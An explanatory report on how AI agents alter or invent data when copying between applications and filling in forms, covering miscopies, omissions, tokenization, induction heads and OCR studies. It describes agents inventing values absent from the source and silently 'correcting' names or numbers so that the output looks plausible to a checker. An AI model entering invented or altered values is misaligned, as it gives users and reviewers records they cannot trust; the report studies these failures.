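# How AI agents alter or invent data when copying between applications and filling in forms

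## What counts as a faithful transfer, and in what ways can it fail?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out tasks by using other software. It opens files, clicks buttons, fills in boxes and calls the functions of other programs. One common use is moving data, such as from an email into a customer record or from a spreadsheet into a web form. In a typical request from the documentation of Anthropic, which develops Claude, the agent is asked to open the customer database in a browser, click "Add Contact" and fill in the name, email and phone number for every row of a contact list. Anthropic's product announcement *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes similar help with forms, dashboards and portals that have no connector, or ready-made link to the agent.

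Agents sometimes enter a value other than the one they were meant to copy. On a forum, a user of a project-management product described an agent whose only job was to copy each new item's start and due dates into two custom fields. The user had built it only because the product's ordinary automation could not copy values, and reported that the agent "occasionally invented values instead of copying". This is one person's account and gives no count of the failures, so it does not show how common they are.

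The source value is the value in the document, screen or record the agent copies from. The target field is where that value belongs, such as a form box or spreadsheet cell. A transfer is faithful if the target field ends up holding the source value, changed only in ways the task permits, or stays empty when there is no source value.

Whether a transfer is faithful depends on what the source says, even when the source is wrong. Suppose a supplier's record gives its name as "Jonson Electrcal Ltd". An agent that copies the name letter for letter has made a faithful transfer, even if a clerk mistyped it. If the company did register under that spelling, an agent that "fixes" it creates a mismatch between the form and the register. The agent usually cannot tell from the record alone whether the spelling is a mistake. Faithful copying therefore carries over errors in the source, although an agent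 can report a suspicious value without altering it. An agent that correctly guesses a missing tax number has still made an unfaithful transfer, because nothing in the source supports the entry.

### The possible outcomes

In an exact copy, every character in the target field matches the source value. A permitted change keeps the value's meaning but alters its form because the instruction or the target field calls for it. For example, the London number 020 7946 0018 may become +44 20 7946 0018 in a box for international numbers. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines copying as reproducing the exact string, with at most small adaptations to a required output format. It gives the example of an agent that copies parameters from a configuration file into a function call.

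A miscopy is a damaged version of the source value. A digit may be missing, doubled or swapped with its neighbour, or reformatting may have changed the value, as when 00447710 becomes 447710. An unrequested correction is a change the agent makes, without being told to, because the value looks wrong. It can be impossible to tell the two apart from the finished form. "Johnson Electrical Ltd" may result from misreading a blurred scan, or from tidying a name that the model had read correctly. The remedy depends on the cause, since a sharper scan helps only with the misreading.

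An omission leaves the target field empty although the source holds its value, and a misplacement puts a correct value in the wrong field. Tests of agents that work across several programs have found both. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, agents that had to copy a chart from Excel into Word often completed only part of the task. Some copied the chart but never switched to Word, and others pasted it in the wrong location. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several applications, describes an agent that failed to switch windows and pasted its data back into the Excel sheet it came from. An agent that loses track of the active window could also paste an account number into the wrong form field, although these examples involve only charts and blocks of cells.

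An invented value is one that the source doesn't support. The most obvious case is when an agent fills in a field for which the source has no information. An agent can also invent a value after forgetting the one it copied. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across computers and phones, lists forgetting copied values among the typical failures of agents that work from screenshots alone. An agent that has forgotten a value might return to the source, leave the field empty, or make up something plausible.

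The harm an error causes depends on which field is wrong. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance when Operator, an early browser agent, ran without its safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected use. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The model is long out of date, and OpenAI does not say whether it miscopied that date or misunderstood the request, but the case shows that an error in one short field can have serious consequences.

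### A running example

An agent has to copy the following record for a fictional British supplier into a customer's registration form, which requires a VAT (value added tax) number. The IBAN is the supplier's international bank account number.

| Field | Source value | Failure that the field can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Jonson Electrcal Ltd | Unrequested correction: the company registered this spelling, which looks like two typing errors. |
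| Company number | 00447710 | Miscopy through a change of format: software that treats the value as a quantity drops the leading zeros. |
| Order reference | 7700700070 | Miscopy: the repeated sevens and zeros make it easy to lose one's place. |
| Date | 03/04/2026 | Miscopy through a change of format: the date is 3 April in British order and March 4 in American order. |
| Phone | 020 7946 0018 | A permitted change gone wrong: the international form must drop the first zero when it adds +44. |
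| IBAN | GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 | Miscopy or unrequested correction: after 1234, the digits 5678 would look more familiar than 5698. |
| VAT number | (none) | Invented value: the form requires an entry and the source has none. |

An omission can also show up in any of the first six fields. Agents are particularly at risk of mixing up the company number, the order reference and the VAT number, because all three look like plain strings of digits. An agent that put the company number in the VAT box would fill a required field but hide the fact that the source has no VAT number. A faithful transfer leaves the VAT box empty, even though the form then can't be submitted.

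### Tokens, schemas and required fields

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. To write each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. The company number 00447710 might take three or four tokens, depending on the model. When a model copies that number, it generates each token afresh, with the original in its context, which is the text and images it can consult at that moment. This procedure does not guarantee that the copy matches the original.

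A model usually acts in other software through a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments that the model fills in. A machine-readable schema lists the request's fields, their types and which ones are required. *Declarative API* (Klepper, 2026) shows how this works for an ordinary web form. Under WebMCP, an experimental feature of Google's Chrome browser, a website's owner adds a few annotations to a form, and the browser presents it to agents as a tool. Klepper's example is a customer support form with boxes for first and last name and a menu for the type of support. In the schema, all the fields hold text, the menu accepts only its three listed options, and only the menu is required. An agent sends its values in one call, and the browser enters them in the form. The user still has to click the submit button unless the site's owner has switched on automatic submission.

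Null explicitly marks a field as having no value. It differs from zero and from the text "N/A", which a database may store as if it were real data. A schema can require a field and still allow null in it, so a request must include the VAT number field but can set it to null if there is no number. If the schema requires the VAT number and accepts only text, the model can't enter null, which is one reason models invent values.

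Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model writes. Before each token, the software rules out every option that would break the schema, then picks from the rest using the model's probabilities. If the schema calls for the letters GB and nine digits, the output will have that format, but the technique does not check whether those digits appear anywhere in the source.

### The routes by which a value travels

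An agent can move a value by reading a screenshot and typing, using the clipboard, reading the text of a page, filling in the arguments of a tool call, or running code. Faithfulness depends mostly on whether the model generates the value again or ordinary software copies it unchanged.

On the screenshot route, software sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action such as clicking a point or typing text. Google and Anthropic both document this pattern. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the "type" action enters literal text that the model has written. The model therefore has to recognise the characters in the image and reproduce them, and it can fail at either step. The picture may also be a reduced copy of the screen, so the tool includes a "zoom" action that returns one region at full resolution for reading small text. Anthropic warns users not to rely on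 the tool for tasks that need perfect precision unless a human oversees the work. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that the route is attractive because it works on any graphical program, including those that offer no interface for other software.

A value the model generates correctly can still be altered before it reaches the application. *WindowsWorld* documents agents whose typing command simulated individual key presses on a machine with Chinese keyboard settings. The system's input software intercepted the characters, treated them as phonetic spelling and corrupted the text.

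To use the clipboard, the agent selects the source value, copies it with a keyboard shortcut, clicks on the target field and pastes. The operating system transfers the characters, so the model cannot misspell them, although it can still select too little or paste in the wrong place. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of computer-use agents, reproduces the instructions given to an OpenAI model in the standard version of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The instructions advise the model to "prefer copying and pasting the text instead of reading and typing" if it is worried about a typing error.

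Agents do not always use the safest available method to copy data. OpenAI observed in January 2025 that when Operator had to copy complex values such as API keys (long random passwords for software) or Bitcoin wallet addresses, it almost always read them off the screen instead of copying and pasting them or sending the output straight to a file. This led to errors. In a related test, Operator had to report the first 60 letters of a genetic sequence. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time.

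A command with "clipboard" in its name does not guarantee a faithful copy either. Agents in *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional software, have a command that places text on the clipboard, but the model writes that text itself as the command's argument. Pasting then reproduces exactly what the model wrote, including any errors.

An agent that reads a page's text does not have to recognise characters in an image. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* can return a page's visible text or its accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, boxes and labels that browsers maintain for screen readers and similar aids. It can also set the value of a form field directly, without simulated typing. The model still writes that value itself, either as text or as a number. Sending the supplier's company number as a number would drop any leading zeros.

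Tool calls can bypass the screen. One function might fetch the supplier's record from a database and another might create the registration, with the model passing the data between them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives an example (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to other systems). An agent has to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a record in Salesforce, a customer database. The whole transcript passes through the model twice, once as the result of the first call and once as an argument of the second. Anthropic cautions that models may be more likely to make copying mistakes when documents are large or data structures complex. It offers no measurements, and the article recommends an alternative that the company supports, but the reasoning follows from the model having to write the data out again for the second call.

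That alternative is for the model to write a short program that copies values between systems without showing them to the model. The program can, for example, move email addresses, phone numbers and names from a spreadsheet to Salesforce. Anthropic's current documentation also specifies that intermediate results stay out of the model's context. Mistakes are still possible, but they take a different form. A program that reads the wrong column copies the wrong value in every row, and one that converts company numbers to integers strips any leading zeros. Code also needs a source where it can find values by field or position. If the values are in a scan or the running text of an email, a model may have to read them first, and if it then writes them into the program itself, it has generated them again.

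Many current agents can use several of these routes and combine them within a task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, gave models code, accessibility data and screenshots together and recorded which they used on 361 desktop tasks. GPT-5.4 used the screen tools in 189 tasks. In 59 of these, it used screenshots only to view the screen and acted on the desktop through the accessibility data. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in only 1 of the 158 tasks in which it used the screen tools. How an agent reads a value therefore has to be established separately from how it enters one, and different models can take different routes with the same tools.

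## Why do models miscopy text that is in front of them?

A language model copies text by generating it one token at a time. For each token, it has to find the matching place in the source, and it can pick the wrong one. If the source is a screenshot, the model can also misread the characters.

### Two ways to find the next token

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses attention heads to retrieve information from earlier text. At each new token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and passes on a mix of their information in proportion to those weights. The heads are arranged in successive layers, so heads in later layers can use the output of earlier ones. Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways such a network could copy text.

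One way to copy a string is by position. To write the seventh digit of a reference, the model keeps track of its place and copies the seventh digit of the source. This gives the right answer for any string, but it is hard for most current models, which use RoPE (rotary position embedding) to represent how far apart two tokens are. Within a string, every source token is the same distance behind its copy, but that distance is greater for longer strings. An attention head that copies ten-digit references by looking back 15 tokens would have to look back 17 for a twelve-digit reference. The model therefore needs some measure of the string's length to copy by position, and a rule it has learned for some lengths may fail at others.

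The other procedure uses context. The model takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same tokens in the source and writes whatever came next there. A circuit called the induction head does this. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) credits its discovery to Elhage and colleagues in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues in 2022. In an early layer, a head records at each token which token came before it. In a later layer, another head looks for a token whose recorded predecessor matches the one just written, and makes the token it finds more likely to come next. Suppose the source contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model has written "w", the later head finds "ax", because "w" preceded it in the source.

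Matching works for text of any length, but it is reliable only if the matched fragment occurs once. The order reference from the running example, 7700700070, repeats some fragments. The table shows a model copying it digit by digit, matching on the last three digits written.

| Written so far | Last three digits | What follows them in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 770 | 770 | 0 |
| 7700 | 700 | 7 in one place, 0 in another |
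| 77007 | 007 | 0 in both places |
| 770070 | 070 | 0 in one place, the end of the number in another |
| 7700700 | 700 | 7 in one place, 0 in another |
| 77007000 | 000 | 7 |
| 770070007 | 007 | 0 in both places |
| 7700700070 | 070 | 0 in one place, the end of the number in another |

If a model copies 7700700070 by matching the last three digits it wrote against the source, it finds two different continuations at four of the eight steps. After writing 7700700, a model that matches the first 700 instead of the second will write 7 where the source has 0. If it then writes 0 and stops, the copy reads 770070070, which is one zero short but looks plausible. Matching on four digits is still ambiguous because 0070 occurs both in the middle of the number and at its end. The model has to match five digits to find a single continuation at every step.

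Wen and colleagues think real models mix the two procedures. Their evidence comes from a small RoPE model that they trained to copy strings of two symbols. Some heads in the first layer concentrated their attention on the markers around the source string, as a network would if it were computing positions. Others showed the diagonal pattern typical of induction heads. The head in the final layer attended to the correct token, but also to wrong tokens nearby, at regular intervals.

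They also proved that a transformer with a single layer and standard position encoding cannot copy all strings of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers with RoPE are enough in principle, for strings up to a limit that depends on the size of the network's parameters. Commercial models have many layers, so their design permits accurate copying. The researchers suggest that training leads models away from the purely positional method.

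### Tests on repetitive strings

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on two tasks. The first was to copy a string of 128 to 4,095 symbols that contained only two different symbols. They built some strings by repeatedly joining two copies of the string so far with a random symbol between them, so that long fragments recur throughout. In other strings, 95% of the symbols were the same letter. They picked symbols that each model reads as single tokens, so an unlucky split into tokens could not have caused the errors.

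The second task was closer to office work. The models received 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from a simulated sensor and had to return the same numbers in square brackets, as a Python list. The readings followed nine kinds of signal, such as a pendulum or a train of pulses, each repeating every 2 to 10 readings.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%, although every input fitted easily into the models' contexts. A single wrong symbol made the whole string count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got half of its 2,000-symbol strings right would make about one mistake in every 2,900 symbols. At least three of the models also had little chance to check their work by reasoning at length, because Gemini ran on a low thinking setting and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with thinking switched off.

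A further experiment isolated the effect of repetition. The researchers took a block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols, repeated it until the string was 1,000 symbols long, and then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more of the blocks survived intact. Length cannot explain the difference, since all the strings were equally long. This result would be expected if the models copy by context, because a more regular string contains more places that look alike.

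The proposed remedy, 2D-RoPE, changes how the model represents position. Each token gets a row number and a column number, and a new row starts at every line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, the seventh digit of the copy is the same number of columns from the seventh digit of the source however long the string is, so the model can copy by position using a fixed column offset.

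To test the idea, the researchers trained pairs of small language models that differed only in their position encoding, then trained them further on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The largest models had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On strings made mostly of one symbol, both of these models copied nearly perfectly at 1,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the standard model copied 26.8% of the strings correctly and the 2D-RoPE model copied all of them. The standard model fell to 0% at both 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while the 2D-RoPE model copied 92% and 61.8% correctly.

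The results for strings with nested repetition are less clear. At 8,000 tokens, the largest 2D-RoPE model scores 87.3% in the paper's main table but 1.8% in its appendix, for what appears to be the same model and settings. A model has to be trained with 2D-RoPE, so someone using an existing agent cannot turn it on.

### Random strings and ordinary values

The researchers say they chose the strings in these tests because they were repetitive. Customer records rarely contain thousands of alternating symbols, so a model might fail on such strings and still copy names and account numbers without trouble.

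Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Copying Under Repetition* by comparing repetitive strings with random ones. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 lowercase letters. Some strings were random, some were made up of blocks of one repeated letter that averaged about 100 letters each, and some were a single letter throughout. Each model variant attempted 50 strings of each kind at each length. Stray quotation marks, spaces and introductory phrases did not count as errors.

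The models copied random strings almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on repetitive ones, either running far past the end or stopping too soon. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 69 times for strings of a single letter and 43 times for strings of blocks, but never for random strings. The random strings were just as long, so length alone does not explain the failures.

When a model copies a run of identical letters, the hard part is stopping at the right point. One tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) turns 300 copies of the letter b into 75 identical tokens of four letters each. The last few tokens copied look the same after 40 tokens as after 70, so matching them to the source cannot show how many remain.

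Guo and colleagues proved a stronger result for one class of transformers, in which position affects only the attention weights and stops affecting them beyond a certain distance. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so if a network keeps adding the same small amount to a running total, the total eventually stops changing because each addition is rounded away. After that, one more b does not change the prediction, so a model that correctly writes the last b must then write another instead of stopping. The proof does not cover RoPE, so it does not establish why commercial models overrun, though the failure it describes resembles the overruns that the researchers saw.

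The small RoPE models trained for comparison had the same weakness, however. Near 2,000 letters, the longest length in their training, they copied on average 97% of random strings, 81% of strings with blocks and 26% of strings of a single letter. The last figure varied widely among the three training runs. A smaller network copied every string of all three kinds at that length. Its first layer recorded each token's distance from the start of its string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. This set of remainders repeats every 5,005 positions, the product of the four numbers. The network's accuracy on random strings collapsed just beyond that length, which is good evidence that it had been copying by position.

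Ordinary names and numbers resemble the random strings more than the repetitive ones. If a string of 1,000 random symbols uses only two different symbols, each possible eight-symbol fragment appears about four times on average. A string of 1,000 random letters rarely contains the same five-letter fragment twice, so a few letters of context are enough to identify a position in it. A random ten-digit number has a less than 3% chance of repeating any three-digit fragment. Of the six values in the supplier's record, only the order reference repeats a three-character fragment.

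An agent that receives the record as text should therefore copy the name, phone number and IBAN correctly nearly every time. This is an inference, since neither study gave the commercial models a string shorter than 30 characters, and most form fields hold fewer. Real identifiers are also less varied than random ones because organisations pad them with zeros, give them shared prefixes and issue them in sequence. If an invoice lists the references 7700700070 and 7700700170, the first seven digits match, and a model that copies by context could start on one and finish on the other. Neither study tested such pairs, but they are a more likely hazard in office work than a run of 300 identical letters. So are long columns of repeating figures, which the sensor task imitates.

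### How numbers split into tokens

The table above is based on a model that handles one digit at a time, but only some models do. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

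If a model splits the order reference into groups of three from the left, it gets 770, 070, 007 and 0. All four tokens are different, so the model can find the next one from the last one it wrote, and the ambiguity in the table disappears. But one wrong token can now change three digits.

Grouping digits into tokens can also cause difficulty when the copy has to leave out spaces. The supplier's IBAN ends in 1234 5698 7654 32. With the spaces, a model that groups digits from the left gets the tokens 123, 4, 569, 8, 765, 4 and 32. If the target field accepts no spaces, the model has to write 123, 456, 987, 654 and 32. Three of those five tokens do not appear in the source, so the model cannot copy them directly. It has to regroup the digits, which requires information about the digits in each token.

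The available experiments on tokenization concern arithmetic, so they bear on copying only indirectly. Singh and Strouse (2024), cited in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations*, found that grouping digits in threes from the left lowers accuracy in arithmetic. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to add three-digit numbers. The models differed only in whether they treated each digit or each whole number as a token. When the researchers varied the split separately for the question and the answer, most of the effect came from how the answer was split. If copying works the same way, how a number is split into tokens matters more when the agent writes it than when the agent reads it. The result may not carry over, however, because addition, unlike copying, requires a calculation for each digit.

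### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The induction heads described so far copy whatever token comes next, whether or not it means anything. Feucht and colleagues found a second kind that copies whole words. They studied four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

To identify the heads, the researchers gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice, each time followed by the same multi-token word. They took the output of a single head just before the second copy of the word and inserted it into a run where the first half of the text was different. Some heads raised the probability of the word's second token even though the first had not yet appeared, which suggests that these "word heads" carry the word as a unit. Other heads, the "token heads", raised the probability of the next token in a random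 sequence. Few of the strongest word heads were also among the strongest token heads. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first token and the word heads to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

The researchers next disabled each set of heads by replacing their output with its average over unrelated text, then had the models continue lists of ten items. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and copy ordinary English ones. Without the word heads, it could still copy nonsense tokens but was less accurate at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9b were less distinct.

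With only 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropping a phrase. In a similar test, Llama-3-8b turned a short program into a different one that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow a brain injury; one patient with it read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot".

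For ordinary words, the two routes produce the same result, and either can make up for a fault in the other. An order reference or an API key has no meaning, so copying it depends on the token route alone. With a name such as "Jonson Electrcal Ltd", token heads would reproduce the registered spelling, but heads that carry meaning could favour "Electrical". The experiments did not include misspelt names, and they disabled heads that are normally active, so they show how a model could replace a name but do not measure how often this happens.

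### Reading from a screen

An agent that works from screenshots must first turn the image into characters, because it has no source tokens to match. Any mistake at that stage carries over into what it writes later. If the agent notes down a misread account number and later types it from its notes, it can copy the notes perfectly and still enter the wrong number.

In OpenAI's January 2025 account of Operator, the agent's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. In one task, it had to go through a DNA-ordering website and report a sentence on the screen, "Upload DNA sequences, please check for non-ATCG characters". It succeeded in all ten attempts, but it failed every time in the test with the genetic sequence. OpenAI says Operator had trouble with random-looking strings in general.

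The score of zero may overstate the problem. The correct answer printed in OpenAI's document has 61 letters, although the task asks for 60. If the graders compared replies with that answer letter by letter, they would have rejected even a perfect reply. The task is also hard and tests more than reading letters, because the agent had to count to 60 and the sequence contains runs of up to five identical letters.

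OpenAI saw similar trouble in tasks that involved API keys and Bitcoin wallets. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with more detailed instructions, while GPT-4o, the model it was based on, did so in 86%. Operator never found an API key among the files on a computer, while GPT-4o found one in 32% of attempts. OpenAI attributes the poor results to the agent's reliance on images and a cursor. This explanation covers errors in editing text as well as reading it, so the gap does not measure misreading alone.

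A random string is therefore easy to copy from text, because its fragments seldom recur, but hard to read from a screen, because the surrounding characters give no help. An unclear letter in an English sentence usually has only one plausible reading, while a blurred character in an API key could be a zero or the letter O. The supplier's IBAN mixes letters and digits, so it should be among the safest values to copy from text and among the riskiest to read from a screenshot. Copying and pasting, as OpenAI advises in its test instructions, avoids both reading and rewriting the value.

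Operator ran on an old model, so its results are not a reliable estimate of a current agent's error rate. A useful retest would give a newer agent the same values twice, once as text and once as a screenshot, to separate reading errors from copying errors. It would also need to record whether the agent typed or pasted each value, since Operator almost always typed.

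## Why do agents correct values they were asked to copy?

Unlike most copying mistakes, an unrequested correction makes a value look better. If an agent enters "Johnson Electrical Ltd" for "Jonson Electrcal Ltd", a person checking the form sees an ordinary company name and has no reason to doubt it. There are three likely causes: the model can produce more probable text instead of the exact characters in the source, its training may have rewarded tidy text, and the instruction often doesn't specify whether to keep errors. Experiments directly support the first cause, but the evidence for the other two is weaker.

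### Likely text and actual text

A language model learns to predict the next token from large amounts of text, so it gives familiar sequences a high probability. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that this would affect even mechanical tasks, where the likelihood of the answer should not matter, and tested this on tasks such as decoding a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence but only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found the same pattern in OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on one cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

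Deciphering is harder than copying, and both models are old. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct test, from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry had 7,344 prompts that asked a model to repeat a sentence exactly, after a few examples of correct repetition. The sentence contained something unusual, such as "prios" for "priors", and the test compared the probabilities the model gave to the original and corrected versions. Small models usually favoured the original, while larger models favoured the correction more often.

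McKenzie and colleagues hypothesize that larger models have stronger expectations about grammatical sentences. The trend depends on the prompt. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that, with one worked example in the prompt, performance on the contest's tasks either no longer depended on model size or recovered in the largest models.

Some invented odds illustrate how the source competes with a model's expectations. Suppose a model has written "Jonson Electr" and must choose between "cal", as in the source, and "ical". Based on ordinary English alone, the odds might be 10,000 to 1 for "ical", while the match with the source gives odds of 1,000,000 to 1 for "cal". Dividing the second by the first gives odds of 100 to 1 for the faithful copy, so the model would correct the spelling about once in every hundred attempts. If a blurred scan reduced the evidence for "cal" to 10,000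 to 1, the two spellings would be equally likely. Real models need not combine evidence so neatly, but the example shows how a model could copy a misspelling from clean text and correct the same misspelling in a scan.

### Altered words on clear pages

Models also correct words that are legible. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, then gave 15 systems clear images of the pages and asked them to extract the text. The altered text was the correct answer, so restoring an original word counted as an error. Most of the systems were vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Two were conventional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which identify characters without using a language model.

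One kind of alteration shuffled the inner letters of a word, turning "standard" into "sdanartd". The table shows how some of the systems handled such words in English. The last column is the product of the other two.

| System | Shuffled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Shuffled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (conventional OCR) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
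| docTR (conventional OCR) | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

The paper classifies only the errors, so the restored share is a share of errors. The paper sometimes describes it as a share of all altered words, which makes the problem look far worse. Even olmOCR, a model built for reading documents, copied most of the shuffled words as written.

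Lee and colleagues attribute the corrections to the models' expectations about language, which conventional OCR lacks. Gemini-3-Flash is a general-purpose model, yet it restored none of the words, so strong expectations evidently do not always lead to correction. The study does not establish what Google did differently.

The model also made more errors on words that hadn't been altered. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages that also contained shuffled words. A misspelt company name might therefore make errors more likely in neighbouring values in a record, though nobody tested this on forms.

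To find out when corrections happen, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the words with shuffled letters and 6.0% of those with look-alike letters, but none of those replaced with random letters, which resemble no real word. It also directed more attention to the word's part of the image when the word was altered than when it was intact, so the corrections probably do not come from overlooking the word.

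The researchers compared the model's internal activity for each altered word with its activity for the original. Of the 20 shuffled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter where the two were most alike. They conclude that a model corrects a word when the alteration barely changes the model's internal representation of it. However, this is a correlation, and they measured the activity in the model's last layer, just before it produces the answer. The similarity there could be high because the model had already selected the original word.

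The finding still suggests what might happen to "Jonson Electrcal Ltd". "Electrcal" lacks one letter and resembles only one common word, so it should be easy to mistake for "Electrical". "Jonson" is a real surname, which gives the model some reason to leave it alone. An agent could plausibly correct one word and keep the other, producing "Jonson Electrical Ltd", which would match neither the register nor the usual spelling. The model restored no shuffled word of eight letters or more, but this is weak evidence that it would leave the nine-letter "Electrcal" alone, because shuffling a long word moves many letters, whereas a typing error usually affects only one.

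### Misspellings in a Uruguayan archive

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, found this kind of uneven correction in real documents. They used 175 page images from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The archive consists mainly of typewritten reports scanned from microfilm, and investigators use it to identify victims and reconstruct events, so the exact names and dates matter. For privacy reasons, they tested only systems they could run on their own computers: four conventional recognisers and 13 vision-language models, one of them in two modes.

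The main measure was the character error rate (CER), which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning switched on had the lowest median CER, 1.72%, against 5.74% for DocTR, the best conventional recogniser. The gap was wider for whole words, with median error rates of 5.01% for Qwen and 25.15% for DocTR. Qwen's mean CER was much higher than its median, at 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

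In the paper, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept "permamentes", which should be "permanentes". DocTR did not appear to correct spelling, but it altered words by misreading characters. Surya made fewer spelling corrections than the other vision-language models, but when a word was hard to read, it often chose an English word instead of a Spanish one. The paper gives a handful of examples of these behaviors and does not count them, so it shows that models correct unevenly but not how often they do so.

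A low CER can hide such changes because it gives every character the same weight. Correcting "avejas" changes one letter, which adds 0.05 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page, the same as misreading an "e" as a "c". Gardella and colleagues also found models replacing people and countries with other people and countries, mostly where the image was clear. Such a replacement may change only a few letters, but the record then refers to a different person or country. The system with the lowest CER may therefore be the wrong choice for moving data into forms. DocTR is not a safe alternative either, because it gets a quarter of the words wrong on a typical page, though a garbled word is easier to notice than a fluent substitute.

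*OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026), a test of handwriting recognition, uses the term "hallucinated correction" and cites character error rates above 100%. Rates that high show that a model wrote a lot of extra text, but not that it corrected anything.

Models sometimes make spelling more archaic instead of modernizing it. *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR* (2025) tested models on Russian books from the 18th century. In 59% of the files, GPT-4o inserted archaic letters that Peter the Great's reforms had abolished before the books were printed. The model probably wrote what it associated with old Russian. Tidying the text would not explain the changes, since they made it less correct.

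### Training and instructions

Commercial models first learn to predict text, then get further training that rewards answers people find helpful. People tend to prefer clean text, so this further training could plausibly encourage corrections. It cannot be the only cause, because most of the models in the "prios" test had learned only to predict text, and the larger ones still favoured the correction. Whether the further training strengthens the tendency is an open question, which could be tested by giving the same misspelt names to a model before and after it.

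There is clearer evidence that models change too much when someone does ask for corrections. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025), GPT-4 found 45.0% of the grammatical errors that human annotators had marked in a standard set of English sentences, but only 42.5% of its changes matched the annotators' corrections. Some of the other changes may have been acceptable alternatives. GECToR-2024, a smaller system trained for the task, found fewer errors (37.2%), but 64.6% of its changes matched.

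The wording of a request affects the balance between catching errors and avoiding unneeded changes. Park and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find as many errors as it could and stopped asking it to preserve the sentence structure. The share of errors it found rose from 51.7% to 54.8%, but the share of its changes that matched the annotators' fell from 52.8% to 48.2%.

An instruction such as "enter the details" is ambiguous. The agent could copy the record exactly, or it could do what a sensible assistant would do, which might include fixing an obvious slip. The right choice depends on what the data is for. A company's registered name has to match the register, but someone who asks an agent to copy a shopping list probably wants "tomatos" corrected.

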